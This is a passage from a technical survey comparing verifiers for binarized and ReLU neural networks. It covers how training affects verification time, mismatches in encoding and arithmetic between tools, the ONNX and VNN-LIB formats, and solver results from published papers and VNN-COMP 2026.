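| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 0 | 123.8 | 206 | 53.91% |
| | 0.00001 | 3.1 | 0.010 | 40.80% |
| | 0.0001 | 2.7 | 0.009 | 38.75% |
| | 0.0005 | 2.1 | 0.009 | 35.17% |

The strongest penalty lowered test accuracy by 2.6 points on MNIST and 18.7 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the weakest penalty gave nearly all the speedup but lowered test accuracy by 13.1 points, though that network's accuracy under a gradient-based attack rose from 15% to 27%. Anyone who quotes the speedup should also quote the accuracy.

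Like total sparsity, the mean bound can be misleading. On MNIST, with the penalty and ordinary training, a ternary network had a mean bound of 4.3 and a BinMask network had one of 3.8, but their highest bounds were 146 and 22. The ternary network took 886 seconds per image to verify, and the BinMask network took 0.66 seconds. A few neurons with high bounds may be enough to make a network hard to verify.

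In the first row of the table, where the penalty is absent, MiniSatCS left 65% of the MNIST queries unsettled after an hour, while the MILP verifier left 24% unsettled after two minutes on the large ReLU network. If Jia and Rinard had dropped the penalty but kept the layout and the solver, the BNN would have been slower to verify than the ReLU network instead of 1,730 times faster.

### Training ReLU networks to be stable

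Training affects real-valued networks in much the same way. Xiao and colleagues started with adversarial training, which uses images that an attack has altered, and added one technique at a time. The same MILP verifier checked all the networks below, which have the small layout and are for MNIST at ε = 0.1.

| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Mean solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
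| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 2,970 |
| + penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 505 | 22.0 |
| + weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 503 | 11.7 |
| + rarely switching ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 278 | 6.43 |
| + ReLU-stability penalty | 98.68% | 101 | 0.49 |

Solve time fell by a factor of about 6,000, and accuracy fell by half a point. The factor is approximate because the first network was tested on 100 images with a one-hour time limit, while the others were tested on all 10,000 with a two-minute limit.

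The last step is the group's main contribution. During training, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the input of every ReLU, and the training objective includes the penalty

$$-\tanh(1 + u\,l).$$

The product $ul$ is negative exactly when the range straddles zero. A range from −1 to 2 gives a penalty of 0.76, and a range from 1 to 3 gives almost −1, so training pushes ranges to one side of zero. The MILP solver then needs one fewer 0/1 variable for each range that no longer straddles zero.

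This penalty alone made verification on MNIST 4 to 13 times faster at strengths that lowered test accuracy by less than half a point. A stronger setting made it 65 times faster but lowered test accuracy by one point. On CIFAR-10, verification was only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster, and test accuracy fell by 3.5 points at ε = 2/255 and by 10.2 points at ε = 8/255. Certified accuracy at the larger radius still rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, mostly because the verifier could finish more proofs in time.

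The number of unstable ReLUs does not fully predict solving time. The small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 averaged 54 unstable ReLUs and took 22 seconds, while the MNIST network in the last row of the table had 101 and took half a second. Xiao and colleagues say they don't know what else makes some of these problems hard. A benchmark therefore can't correct for differences in training by matching networks on one statistic. It has to run every verifier on the same weights or treat training as part of what it measures.

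### Varying the training on purpose

The training method can also be a factor in the experiment. A full factorial design tests every combination of factor levels, which shows whether the effect of one factor depends on another. For verifiers, that would mean running every tool on networks from each training method.

One VNN-COMP benchmark fixes the network layout but varies the dataset and training method. The team that develops the CORA verifier at the Technical University of Munich used a ReLU network with seven layers of 250 neurons. They trained it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using standard training, interval bound propagation and their own set-based method on each dataset. Interval bound propagation trains on the worst output that interval arithmetic allows, and set-based training pushes the whole set of possible outputs to be small. Ladner and colleagues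 list nine networks, 60 properties and 180 queries, so each property is presumably checked on three networks that differ only in their training. The total time budget is 1.5 hours, or 30 seconds per query on average.

In the 2026 competition, the two best tools each settled 152 queries, with 127 counterexamples and 25 proofs. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry, settled 147, so the benchmark hardly separates good verifiers from each other. Its structure is more useful for studying how training affects difficulty, but the competition's summary tables combine the results for all nine networks. The organisers publish times for individual queries, so anyone could split them by training method.

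The design is only partly factorial because it has one layout, one number format and one network in each cell. With a single network per cell, readers cannot distinguish the effect of the training method from that of the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. The seed's effect can be large. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, trained a convolutional layout four ways with five seeds each and kept the best three. Even after this selection, one method (SABR) had a mean verified accuracy of 12.6% on SVHN, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Jia and Rinard report one run per setting, citing limited computing resources.

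### What "identical training" can mean

A BNN and a ReLU network can share only part of a training recipe, unlike two networks in the same number format. The recipes used in the 2020 comparison overlap more than one might expect.

| | BNNs (Jia and Rinard) | ReLU networks (Xiao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 200 | 70 on MNIST, 250 on CIFAR-10 |
| Optimiser and first learning rate | Adam, 0.0001 | Adam, 0.0001 |
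| Attack strength | rises to ε over the first half | rises to ε over the first half |
| Help for the verifier | BinMask, bound penalty on large networks | sparser weights, fewer ReLUs, stability penalty |

Training both networks for the same number of epochs would be easy but would do little to make the comparison fair. The sign function in a BNN has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training has to use a substitute gradient. With the usual substitute, standard adversarial training gave the large BNN a certified accuracy of only 11.13% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Jia and Rinard raised this to 20.08% by retuning the substitute at every epoch to make the training attack as strong as possible. ReLU networks don't need this step, so requiring the same recipe for both would handicap whichever kind of network it was not written for.

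A better rule is equal tuning effort, where each side may use whatever methods it likes but gets the same number of attempts or the same amount of computing time to find good settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, applied such a rule to rival methods of certified training, all for real-valued networks. They kept one convolutional layout and gave every method 300 trials per task, in three automated searches of 100. The searches covered both general settings, such as the learning rate, and settings specific to each method.

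Unequal tuning distorted earlier comparisons. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the older method CROWN-IBP gained almost 6 points of test accuracy over its best published result. At ε = 8/255, the old and new methods performed about equally well, so much of the progress reported at that radius may have come from better tuning. Unequal tuning can distort a comparison of BNNs with ReLU networks at least as easily, because they differ more than these methods do.

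Researchers often choose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images instead, and the results were worse in every case. A cross-format comparison should therefore use validation images for tuning, because otherwise the results will be inflated more for the side that tries more settings.

Equal effort could mean an equal number of trials or equal computing time. Kaulen and colleagues needed up to 1,585 hours for complete verification of the final candidates for one method and task, so during the search they had to rank settings with a faster, incomplete verifier. A BNN team could verify every trial exactly. It would therefore get better feedback from the same number of trials, and it could also run more trials in the same computing time. Computing time seems the fairer unit because fast verification is an advantage of BNNs, provided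 that the time counted includes both training and verification and that each side reports how many settings it tried.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

Kaulen and colleagues also object to reporting one network per method. Certified training has settings that trade test accuracy for certified accuracy, so the setting chosen for each method can decide which one looks better. They compare Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

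The same idea works with certified accuracy and verification time. The table below applies it to MNIST at ε = 0.1, with the four networks from the 2020 comparison and one from Koller and colleagues. Koller and colleagues verify their networks with a single pass of bound propagation and no splitting, which is sound but incomplete. Verifying all 10,000 test images this way takes about 30 minutes.

| Network | Verifier | Certified accuracy | Time per image (s) |
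|---|---|---|---|
| Small BNN | SAT | 89.29% | 0.016 |
| Large BNN | SAT | 91.68% | 0.11 |
| Real-valued, set-based training | single pass | 95.89% | about 0.18 |
| Small ReLU | MILP | 94.33% | 5.5 |
| Large ReLU | MILP | 95.6% | 157 |

The times come from different machines, and the 95.89% is the mean of the best three of five training runs, so small differences mean nothing, but large ones are still informative. The single-pass network removes both MILP rows from the Pareto front, because it is at least 30 times faster and its certified accuracy is as high or higher. The large BNN's speed advantage falls from 1,410-fold to less than twofold when the comparison is with a real-valued network that certifies 4 percentage points more of the images.

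This result may be specific to an easy dataset. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the single pass gave the set-based networks a mean certified accuracy of 37.79%. That is higher than the large BNN's 30.49% but lower than the 45.93% that the MILP verifier reached on the small ReLU network. On TinyImageNet, the single pass could certify almost nothing. The shape of the front must be measured for each task, and nobody seems to have measured it yet for BNNs and real-valued networks with equal tuning.

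## Can different verifiers be given exactly the same question?

It is easy to give verifiers the same weights and queries if they all accept the same kind of network. It is much harder when one tool works on Boolean formulas and another on ReLU networks, because the tools may support different operations, search different sets of inputs and assume different arithmetic. Any of these differences can change the correct answer to a query and the time needed to find it.

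### Operations that some tools lack

Several verifiers can't read a BNN because they don't support its sign function. Ladner and colleagues report that Bright, a VNN-COMP 2026 entry, handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations. In 2023, the competition added a benchmark of BNNs for recognising traffic signs, and only four of the seven tools produced results on it, according to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023).

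Verifiers that support the sign function natively may still treat values at or near zero differently. At exactly zero, the sign functions in the BNN papers by Amir and colleagues and by Jia and Rinard return 1, whereas the standard Sign operator in ONNX, the usual file format for networks, returns 0. Amir and colleagues' extension of Marabou also replaces "below zero" with "at most −δ", where δ is a small constant, because its linear solver works with non-strict bounds. This is harmless if the neuron's inputs are whole numbers and δ is small enough. The example neuron from the background section can only produce −0.9, −0.4, 0.1 or 0.6 before the sign function, so any δ up to 0.4 is safe. With continuous inputs, the sum can come arbitrarily close to zero, so the verifier could miss a violation that occurs when the sum is between −δ and 0.

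When verifiers don't support a feature of a network, benchmark authors often rewrite the network to remove it. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks that naturally have several parallel computation paths. Its author stacked the paths into a single fully connected network because many tools accept only that form. The rewritten network computes the same function but may be easier or harder to verify. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, deliberately rewrites networks to have more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

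### Translating a binarized neuron into ReLUs

A BNN can be rewritten too. For any whole number $t$,

$$\text{ReLU}(t+1) - \text{ReLU}(t)$$

is 1 when $t$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If $t$ is 3, the difference is 4 − 3, and if $t$ is −1, both terms are zero. The example neuron outputs 1 when $x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3$ is at least 2. Since $\neg x_2$ is $1 - x_2$, this means that $t = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1$ is at least 0, and the neuron becomes

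$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1).$$

Each binarized neuron becomes two ReLUs, so the small convolutional layout from the 2020 comparison, with 4,804 hidden neurons, would need 9,608 ReLUs. The translation is exact for whole-number inputs, but between whole numbers its output rises gradually where the BNN's output jumps. The table compares the translation with the original neuron and with the cardinality constraint that a SAT-based tool would use.

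| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | $x_1 - x_2 + x_3$ | Original neuron | "At least 2 true" | ReLU translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

With every input at 0.5, the translated neuron outputs 0.5, which no BNN can produce. In the last row, all three versions give different outputs. The original neuron switches when the weighted sum reaches 0.8, and the cardinality constraint raises that threshold to 1. This change is valid only if the sum is a whole number.

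A tool that treats the inputs as continuous can therefore report false counterexamples. Suppose a BNN has two binary inputs and four hidden neurons, which check the conditions "$x_1$ or $x_2$", "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", "not $x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$". An output neuron fires if all four conditions hold. It can never fire on binary inputs, because each of the four possible inputs breaks one condition. But if both inputs are 0.5, the two terms in every condition add up to 1, so every translated hidden neuron outputs 1, and so does the output neuron. The hidden values are all valid, so the mistake can be found only by checking the inputs. A tool with native support for the sign function would make the same mistake if its query allowed any input between 0 and 1.

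The continuous box contains all the whole-number inputs, so if a tool proves the property for the box, the proof is also valid for the BNN. But a counterexample may be spurious, because its inputs may not be whole numbers, and a tool that stops at a spurious counterexample has not settled the query.

### Which inputs belong to the query

The whole-number query is the right one for Jia and Rinard's networks, even though the original images form a continuous box, because these networks first round each pixel to a whole-number level. Rounding makes values jump, so a ReLU network, whose output changes continuously with its input, can't reproduce it. A translator therefore has to leave out the rounding step and give the verifier the possible levels directly. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, each pixel has one or two possible levels.

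The traffic-sign benchmark is less clear-cut. It uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently in steps of the usual 0 to 255 scale. Camera images have only whole-number values on that scale, but the benchmark's queries also allow fractional values such as 100.37. If every counterexample contains a fractional value, a tool that searches only whole-number images should return unsat, and a tool that searches all the allowed values should return sat. Both answers would be correct for the inputs searched, so the benchmark has to specify which inputs count.

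### Two ways to enforce whole-number inputs

A MILP solver can simply declare the inputs to be integers. It doesn't need the ReLU translation either, because one 0/1 variable $y$ and two inequalities describe the example neuron:

$$2y \;\le\; x_1 + (1 - x_2) + x_3 \;\le\; 1 + 2y.$$

If $y$ is 1, at least two terms must be true, and if $y$ is 0, at most one can be. This is close to the encoding that Jia and Rinard gave to a pseudo-Boolean solver. But this encoding only helps tools built on integer programming. A verifier based on bound propagation normally takes a continuous box as input.

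The alternative is to build the restriction into the network and the property, as Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did for SAT ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark made from Boolean formulas. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, describe the construction in full. Each network has one hidden layer and two outputs. For every clause of the formula, one ReLU computes

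$$\text{ReLU}(1 - \text{number of true terms}),$$

which is 1 if the clause is broken and 0 if it holds. The first output, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of these values, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The second output adds up a penalty for each input:

$$y_2 = \sum_i \big(x_i - \text{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big).$$

The penalty is zero when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, peaking at 0.5 in the middle. The query is whether some input with each $x_i$ between 0 and 1 gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. Such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For the four conditions above, setting both inputs to 0.5 still gives $y_1 = 1$, but also $y_2 = 1$, which violates the second constraint.

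An incorrect penalty will make the benchmark's answers wrong. Manino and colleagues found that an earlier published condition, meant to keep inputs near 0 or 1, held for every value from 0 to 1 and so excluded none of them.

The VNN-COMP benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. The formulas are built so that their answers are known without running a solver. In the version that Manino and colleagues describe, the generator makes a satisfiable formula by choosing an assignment and adding random clauses that agree with it. It makes an unsatisfiable formula by starting with the contradiction "$x_1$ and not $x_1$" and repeatedly replacing a clause with two longer copies, one with "or $x_k$" added and the other with "or not $x_k$". Doing this once to each half of the contradiction gives the four conditions used above.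 Each replacement can be undone in one logical step, so these formulas always have short proofs of unsatisfiability and may be easier for a SAT solver than unsatisfiable formulas in general.

The extra output constraint works with any verifier that supports ReLU and can handle two output conditions at once, but it makes the problem harder. Every free input adds an unstable ReLU, because that ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1. A typical MNIST digit has about 150 free pixels under Jia and Rinard's coarse rounding, so the constraint would add about 150 unstable ReLUs. The easiest of Xiao and colleagues' small MNIST networks in the previous section had only 101 in total. A pixel with more than two levels would need several 0/1 inputs, as it does in the SAT encoding.

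A SAT solver needs no extra work to handle whole-number inputs, so using this translation for every other tool would make the answers comparable but bias the times. It seems fairer to fix the function and the set of inputs and let each team choose its own encoding. Any counterexample can then be checked against the original BNN.

### What "exact" means in different arithmetics

A verifier can only be exact with respect to a mathematical description of the network. For a BNN, that description can match the deployed program, because the hidden layers count in whole numbers, which computers do without error. But the batch-normalisation constants are usually still floating-point numbers, so a program that multiplies by $k$ and adds $b$ might disagree with the SAT encoding if a bound is very close to a whole number. The example neuron's bound, 1.8, is far enough from one. A program that stores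 the rounded bounds and only compares counts with them avoids the problem entirely.

Most exact verifiers of real-valued networks ignore rounding, although even the order of additions can affect a floating-point result. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, an activation function that divides $x$ by $1 + |x|$. In real arithmetic, its output never falls as $x$ rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, its output is 0.9375 when $x$ is 15, but 0.93749994 when $x$ is about 0.000003 larger. A verifier that reasons about real numbers should prove that the function never decreases, while one that models 32-bit arithmetic should find a counterexample.

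Rounding also allowed Jia and Rinard to fool image classifiers that an exact verifier had declared robust. Their attack worked against every implementation they tried, on both CPUs and GPUs. The implementations made different rounding errors, so an input that fooled one did not necessarily fool another. Once deployed, the same real-valued network computes slightly different functions on different implementations. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest that verifiers that account for rounding should state which implementations their results cover.

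Modelling floating-point arithmetic precisely is possible but difficult. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. PyRAT, a VNN-COMP 2026 entry, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers, while many of the other entries implicitly assume real arithmetic. Two tools that return "unsat" for the same file can therefore be giving different guarantees.

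### ONNX and VNN-LIB

The competition gives every tool the same two files. One is in ONNX, which stores a trained network as a graph of standard operations with their weights. The other is in VNN-LIB, which specifies the conditions a counterexample must meet. VNN-LIB 1.0 takes its notation from SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning and could refer to only one network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, add that solvers had implemented incompatible variants of the language and that queries could not specify their number types. A file could therefore give the bounds of a box without showing whether the query was about real numbers or 32-bit ones.

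Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, and each query must declare its networks, their inputs and outputs, and the type and shape of each. After a line with the version number, the SAT ReLU query for the four conditions above could look like this:

```
(declare-network formula
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
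(assert (>= Y[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= Y[1] 0.0))
```

The word "real" explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though this may be unsound for the program that actually runs. Writing "float32" instead makes the query about the floating-point network, but ONNX has no formal semantics, so there is no official definition of what that network computes. Roy and colleagues work around this by defining VNN-LIB relative to an abstract interface, which someone must fill in for each version of ONNX. A working group has been developing semantics for part of ONNX since 2024 but has no release date yet.

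Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one query, which could help check translations. A user could declare a BNN and its ReLU version in the same query and require their inputs to be equal and their outputs to differ. An unsat answer would show that the two networks agree on all permitted inputs. The verifier would need to support both the sign function and queries about several networks.

Every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 specification. Tools could handle most of these and used version 1.0 when a specification contained something they didn't support.

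### What Boolean tools still need

Version 2.0 can describe whole-number inputs, but not in a form that suits every tool. A query can declare an integer input if the ONNX network itself accepts integers. But most verifiers need the query to permit real arithmetic, and a query that does so must use the type "real" throughout, so it can't declare integer inputs. It can instead state "$x$ equals 0 or $x$ equals 1" for every free input. This is short and legal, but VNN-COMP specifications have traditionally been lists of alternative boxes, and 150 free pixels would need $2^{150}$ boxes in that form.

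ONNX also has no operation for a cardinality constraint. It represents a binarized neuron as multiplication by weights that happen to be +1 or −1, followed by batch normalisation and a sign function. A SAT-based tool has to recognise this pattern, compute the integer bound and choose the sign function's output at zero. Two tools could do this differently and produce different formulas. Using DIMACS, the standard file format for SAT solvers, wouldn't solve this problem because it contains only clauses, and a solver like MiniSatCS gets its speed from handling cardinality constraints directly.

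Benchmark authors could close most of this gap by publishing each BNN's integer bounds and permitted input levels with the ONNX file. VNN-LIB 2.0 already lets tools declare which kinds of query they support, so a future version could define a Boolean query that both SAT-based and other verifiers could accept.

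## What have comparisons on identical networks found?

SAT has modestly outperformed integer programming on the same BNNs and queries. In the most direct test, SAT solved about 30% more queries within the time limit. The BNN experiments also include a speed ratio of about 5,100, but it is between two SAT solvers that share most of their code. Almost no experiments have run a SAT-based tool and a leading real-valued verifier on the same network.

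### SAT against integer programming

Narodytska and colleagues ran the test that Jia and Rinard later cited as evidence that SAT suits BNNs better than integer programming. They trained BNNs with 500 hidden neurons on three datasets: MNIST, MNIST with rotated digits, and MNIST with patches of photographs behind the digits. For each dataset they picked 200 correctly classified images, 20 per digit, and let grey values change by up to 1, 3 or 5 steps. Every method had 300 seconds per query.

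The integer-programming method encoded each neuron as linear inequalities over integer variables and passed them to SCIP, a general-purpose solver. The SAT method used sequential counters to translate the neurons into clauses and ran the solver Glucose on the resulting formulas, which averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

A third method, guided SAT, uses the same clauses but splits the network after its first block of neurons. It finds a permitted image and the first block's output for it, then checks whether the rest of the network would misclassify that output. If so, the image is a counterexample. Otherwise, the solver finds a set of first-block values that rules out a misclassification and excludes every image that produces those values. The search repeats until it finds a counterexample or no permitted images remain.

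The table gives the number of queries solved out of 200, with the mean time for the solved queries in brackets.

| Dataset | ε | Integer programming | SAT | Guided SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 130 (31.5 s) | 180 (77.3 s) | 171 (34.1 s) |
| | 3 | 148 (29.0 s) | 187 (77.6 s) | 181 (35.1 s) |
| | 5 | 165 (29.1 s) | 191 (79.5 s) | 188 (36.3 s) |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 125 (10.9 s) | 179 (57.4 s) | 197 (13.5 s) |
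| | 3 | 155 (9.3 s) | 193 (61.5 s) | 198 (13.7 s) |
| | 5 | 170 (11.3 s) | 196 (62.7 s) | 198 (13.7 s) |
| Photo backgrounds | 1 | 143 (40.8 s) | 191 (18.3 s) | 191 (12.8 s) |
| | 3 | 67 (52.7 s) | 107 (43.8 s) | 119 (44.6 s) |
| | 5 | 70 (53.8 s) | 104 (48.8 s) | 116 (47.4 s) |

Of the 1,800 queries, integer programming solved 1,173, plain SAT 1,528 and guided SAT 1,559. Integer programming had a much lower mean time than plain SAT on the first two datasets, but that mean leaves out the queries it failed to solve, so we can't tell from it which method was faster on the queries both solved. Integer programming may still have been faster on the easy queries, because a SAT solver has to load millions of clauses before it can start.

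On the photo backgrounds at ε = 1, SAT's lead came mostly from proofs. It proved 138 images robust, compared with 96 for integer programming, and found 53 counterexamples, compared with 47. At ε = 5 there was almost no robustness to prove, and SAT found 101 counterexamples to integer programming's 70.

This is good evidence that Glucose beat SCIP on small BNNs in 2018, but weaker evidence about integer programming in general, because a commercial solver such as Gurobi might have come closer to Glucose's performance.

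### Four solvers on the same BNNs

Jia and Rinard tested their solver separately from their training methods, using 40 test images per network and a one-hour limit. They compared it with RoundingSat, a pseudo-Boolean solver; Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver that compiles cardinality constraints into sorting circuits as needed; and unmodified MiniSat with sequential counters. The table gives mean solving times in seconds for the ten networks on which all four solvers ran. "Penalty" means the training penalty on high cardinality bounds.

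| Network | Training | MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | Z3 | MiniSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | standard, BinMask | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 2.249 |
| MNIST, large | standard, BinMask, penalty | 0.664 | 33.9 | 146.6 | 225.9 |
| MNIST, small | adversarial, BinMask | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| MNIST, large | adversarial, ternary, penalty | 0.034 | 2.941 | 2.093 | 173.9 |
| MNIST, large | adversarial, BinMask, penalty | 0.005 | 0.088 | 0.530 | 0.242 |
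| CIFAR-10, small | standard, ternary | 0.267 | 0.361 | 411.6 | 327.3 |
| CIFAR-10, small | standard, BinMask | 0.003 | 0.081 | 0.590 | 3.981 |
| CIFAR-10, large | standard, BinMask, penalty | 1.415 | 19.2 | 3,515 | 168.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small | adversarial, BinMask | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| CIFAR-10, large | adversarial, BinMask, penalty | 0.009 | 0.218 | 0.768 | 0.224 |

MiniSatCS was the fastest on every network, and RoundingSat came second on nine of the ten. MiniSat took between 25 and about 5,100 times as long as MiniSatCS. MiniSatCS is MiniSat with native constraints added, so this is close to a controlled test of that change. However, Jia and Rinard also made MiniSatCS guess true or false at random instead of reusing a variable's last value, because they found this was faster on BNNs. If MiniSat kept its default settings, some of the gap comes from this difference in guessing.

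A smaller translation did not reliably make MiniSat faster. Jia and Rinard also tried cardinality networks, which need fewer clauses than sequential counters when bounds are high, on two of the neural networks. The mean time fell from 0.060 to 0.034 seconds on one and rose from 0.242 to 0.388 seconds on the other. Both neural networks have low bounds, so the change could remove few clauses.

RoundingSat's mean time was between 1.4 and about 90 times MiniSatCS's. The low figure, from the ternary CIFAR-10 network, is misleading because MiniSatCS's slowest run there took 5.7 seconds and accounts for more than half of its mean. The median times on that network were 0.006 seconds for MiniSatCS and 0.098 seconds for RoundingSat, a sixteenfold difference.

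Timeouts make a similar gap look smaller in the mean times for two harder networks, both with the large CIFAR-10 layout, adversarial training and no penalty. RoundingSat's means were only 1.5 and 2.1 times those of MiniSatCS. But MiniSatCS hit the time limit on two of the 40 queries for each network, and these timeouts account for 180 seconds of its means of 206 and 242 seconds. The medians differ by factors of about 10 and 25. On one of these networks, MiniSat ran out of memory and Z3 timed out on every query.

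MiniSatCS takes a few milliseconds on most of the networks in the table, so the ratios mostly reflect performance on easy queries. The solvers compared are also all Boolean or near-Boolean. RoundingSat is the closest to a MILP solver because it uses linear programming to speed up its search.

Jia and Rinard also report that MiniSatCS is several orders of magnitude faster than an earlier BNN verifier based on Glucose. However, they took the earlier verifier's times from its paper, so the two verifiers ran on networks that shared only the layout of their layers. Jia and Rinard's network had different weights, kept more of the input's grey levels and was about two percentage points more accurate.

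### Newer solvers and the same order of finish

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built native BNN constraints into a more modern SAT solver, CryptoMiniSat. They tested the result, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, on an existing set of 960 robustness queries for BNNs of various sizes. These queries limit how many input bits an attacker may flip, not how far each grey value may change.

The property holds in 125 of the queries. With a limit of 500 seconds and 16 GB of memory, CryptoMiniSat-BNN solved all 125, RoundingSat solved 123, and CaDiCaL, working on translated clauses, solved 77. CryptoMiniSat-BNN was on average 3 times faster than RoundingSat and 26 times faster than CaDiCaL, counting only the queries that both solvers in each comparison solved. The 26-fold figure probably understates the difference because it excludes the 48 queries that CaDiCaL did not solve. All three solvers had to write proofs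 as they ran, which may have slowed some more than others.

CaDiCaL is far more advanced than the MiniSat of 2020, so better search has not made up for the disadvantage of translating constraints into clauses. RoundingSat finished between the native solver and the clause-based one, as it had on most of Jia and Rinard's networks. Two research groups using different BNNs have therefore ranked the solvers in much the same order.

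Yang and colleagues also compared their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, with MiniSatCS on all 960 queries, without proofs and with 4 GB of memory. Both solved every query, but CryptoMiniSat-BNN was about twice as fast. Its slowest query took 75 seconds, compared with 309 seconds for MiniSatCS.

CryptoMiniSat-BNN may outperform MiniSatCS partly because it learns shorter clauses. Suppose a neuron's output is false, which requires fewer than two of its terms to be true, but ten of them already are. MiniSatCS learns a clause that contains all ten terms, whereas CryptoMiniSat-BNN learns one that contains only two. The shorter clause rules out far more combinations of values. But CryptoMiniSat also has newer search techniques than MiniSat, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

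A test of counting, in which a tool estimates how many inputs break the property, used the same 960 queries. The ApproxMC family of counters does this by adding random constraints that each remove about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to list. Within 5,000 seconds, ApproxMC handled 770 queries using clauses, 816 using pseudo-Boolean constraints and 868 using native BNN constraints. The counting method matters as well as the representation. Ganak, an exact counter that works on clauses, handled 424 queries, and an exact pseudo-Boolean counter handled none.

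### Marabou against itself

Amir and colleagues compared Marabou only with other configurations of Marabou and left the comparison with SAT-based tools to future work. They ran 500 queries, 50 at each of ten radii, on an MNIST network with six blocks of 10 to 50 neurons. They allowed each query up to 5,000 seconds on eight cores.

Marabou solved 458 queries with all its new features switched on, and 436 when it didn't merge consecutive linear layers. How it split hard queries mattered far more. The new strategy splits on whether a chosen neuron outputs −1 or 1. The older strategy halves the range of an input, which achieves little when there are 784 inputs, and Marabou solved only 218 queries with it. A rival compared with Marabou on the older setting would have looked much stronger, even though the network, queries and verifier were the same.

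On a partly binarized network for recognising clothes, Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries with a two-hour limit per query. On average, the 138 proofs took 9 seconds and the 65 counterexamples took 1,318 seconds. Proofs are more often the harder part for SAT solvers, so a benchmark's mix of true and false properties could favour one kind of tool.

### General verifiers on traffic-sign BNNs

The traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 comes closest to showing how leading general verifiers perform on BNNs. It has three networks for recognising German road signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each, nearly all of them binary. Each network is tested on three images at five radii, for a total of 45 queries with a limit of 480 seconds each.

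Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, and that no tool proved any property. Vibecheck is a new verifier that its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, and PyRAT computes guaranteed ranges for each layer.

A successful attack is enough to find a counterexample, so these results are weak evidence of how well the tools can verify a BNN. One likely reason for the lack of proofs is that the sign function enlarges small uncertainties. If the input to a ReLU lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output lies between 0 and 0.01. A sign function with the same input range could return either −1 or 1, so a tiny change to an image can leave a verifier with almost no information about the next layer's inputs.

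No dedicated BNN solver took part, and it isn't clear that one would have done better. The traffic-sign networks are not too big by the measure of Jia and Rinard's large CIFAR-10 layout, which has about 2.5 million weights before training removes most of them. But the benchmark's description doesn't mention training for sparse weights or low cardinality bounds. Without such training, MiniSatCS often timed out even on MNIST.

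The inputs are also much larger, with up to 12,288 colour values per image. At a radius of 15, each colour value can take up to 31 whole-number values, which requires 30 Boolean variables in Jia and Rinard's encoding. The input alone therefore needs almost 370,000 variables for the largest images, whereas a typical MNIST digit needs about 150 under their coarse rounding.

### NeuralSAT among the real-valued verifiers

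NeuralSAT is the main test of SAT-style search on ordinary networks. It finished fourth of 13 tools in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 with a score of 1,725.5, behind α,β-CROWN (2,344.0), Vibecheck (2,278.6) and PyRAT (1,813.6). All four ran on the same type of cloud machine with a graphics processor. NeuralSAT settled 2,637 of the 3,373 queries, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. The organisers also counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample, and a tool can lose many points for such answers.

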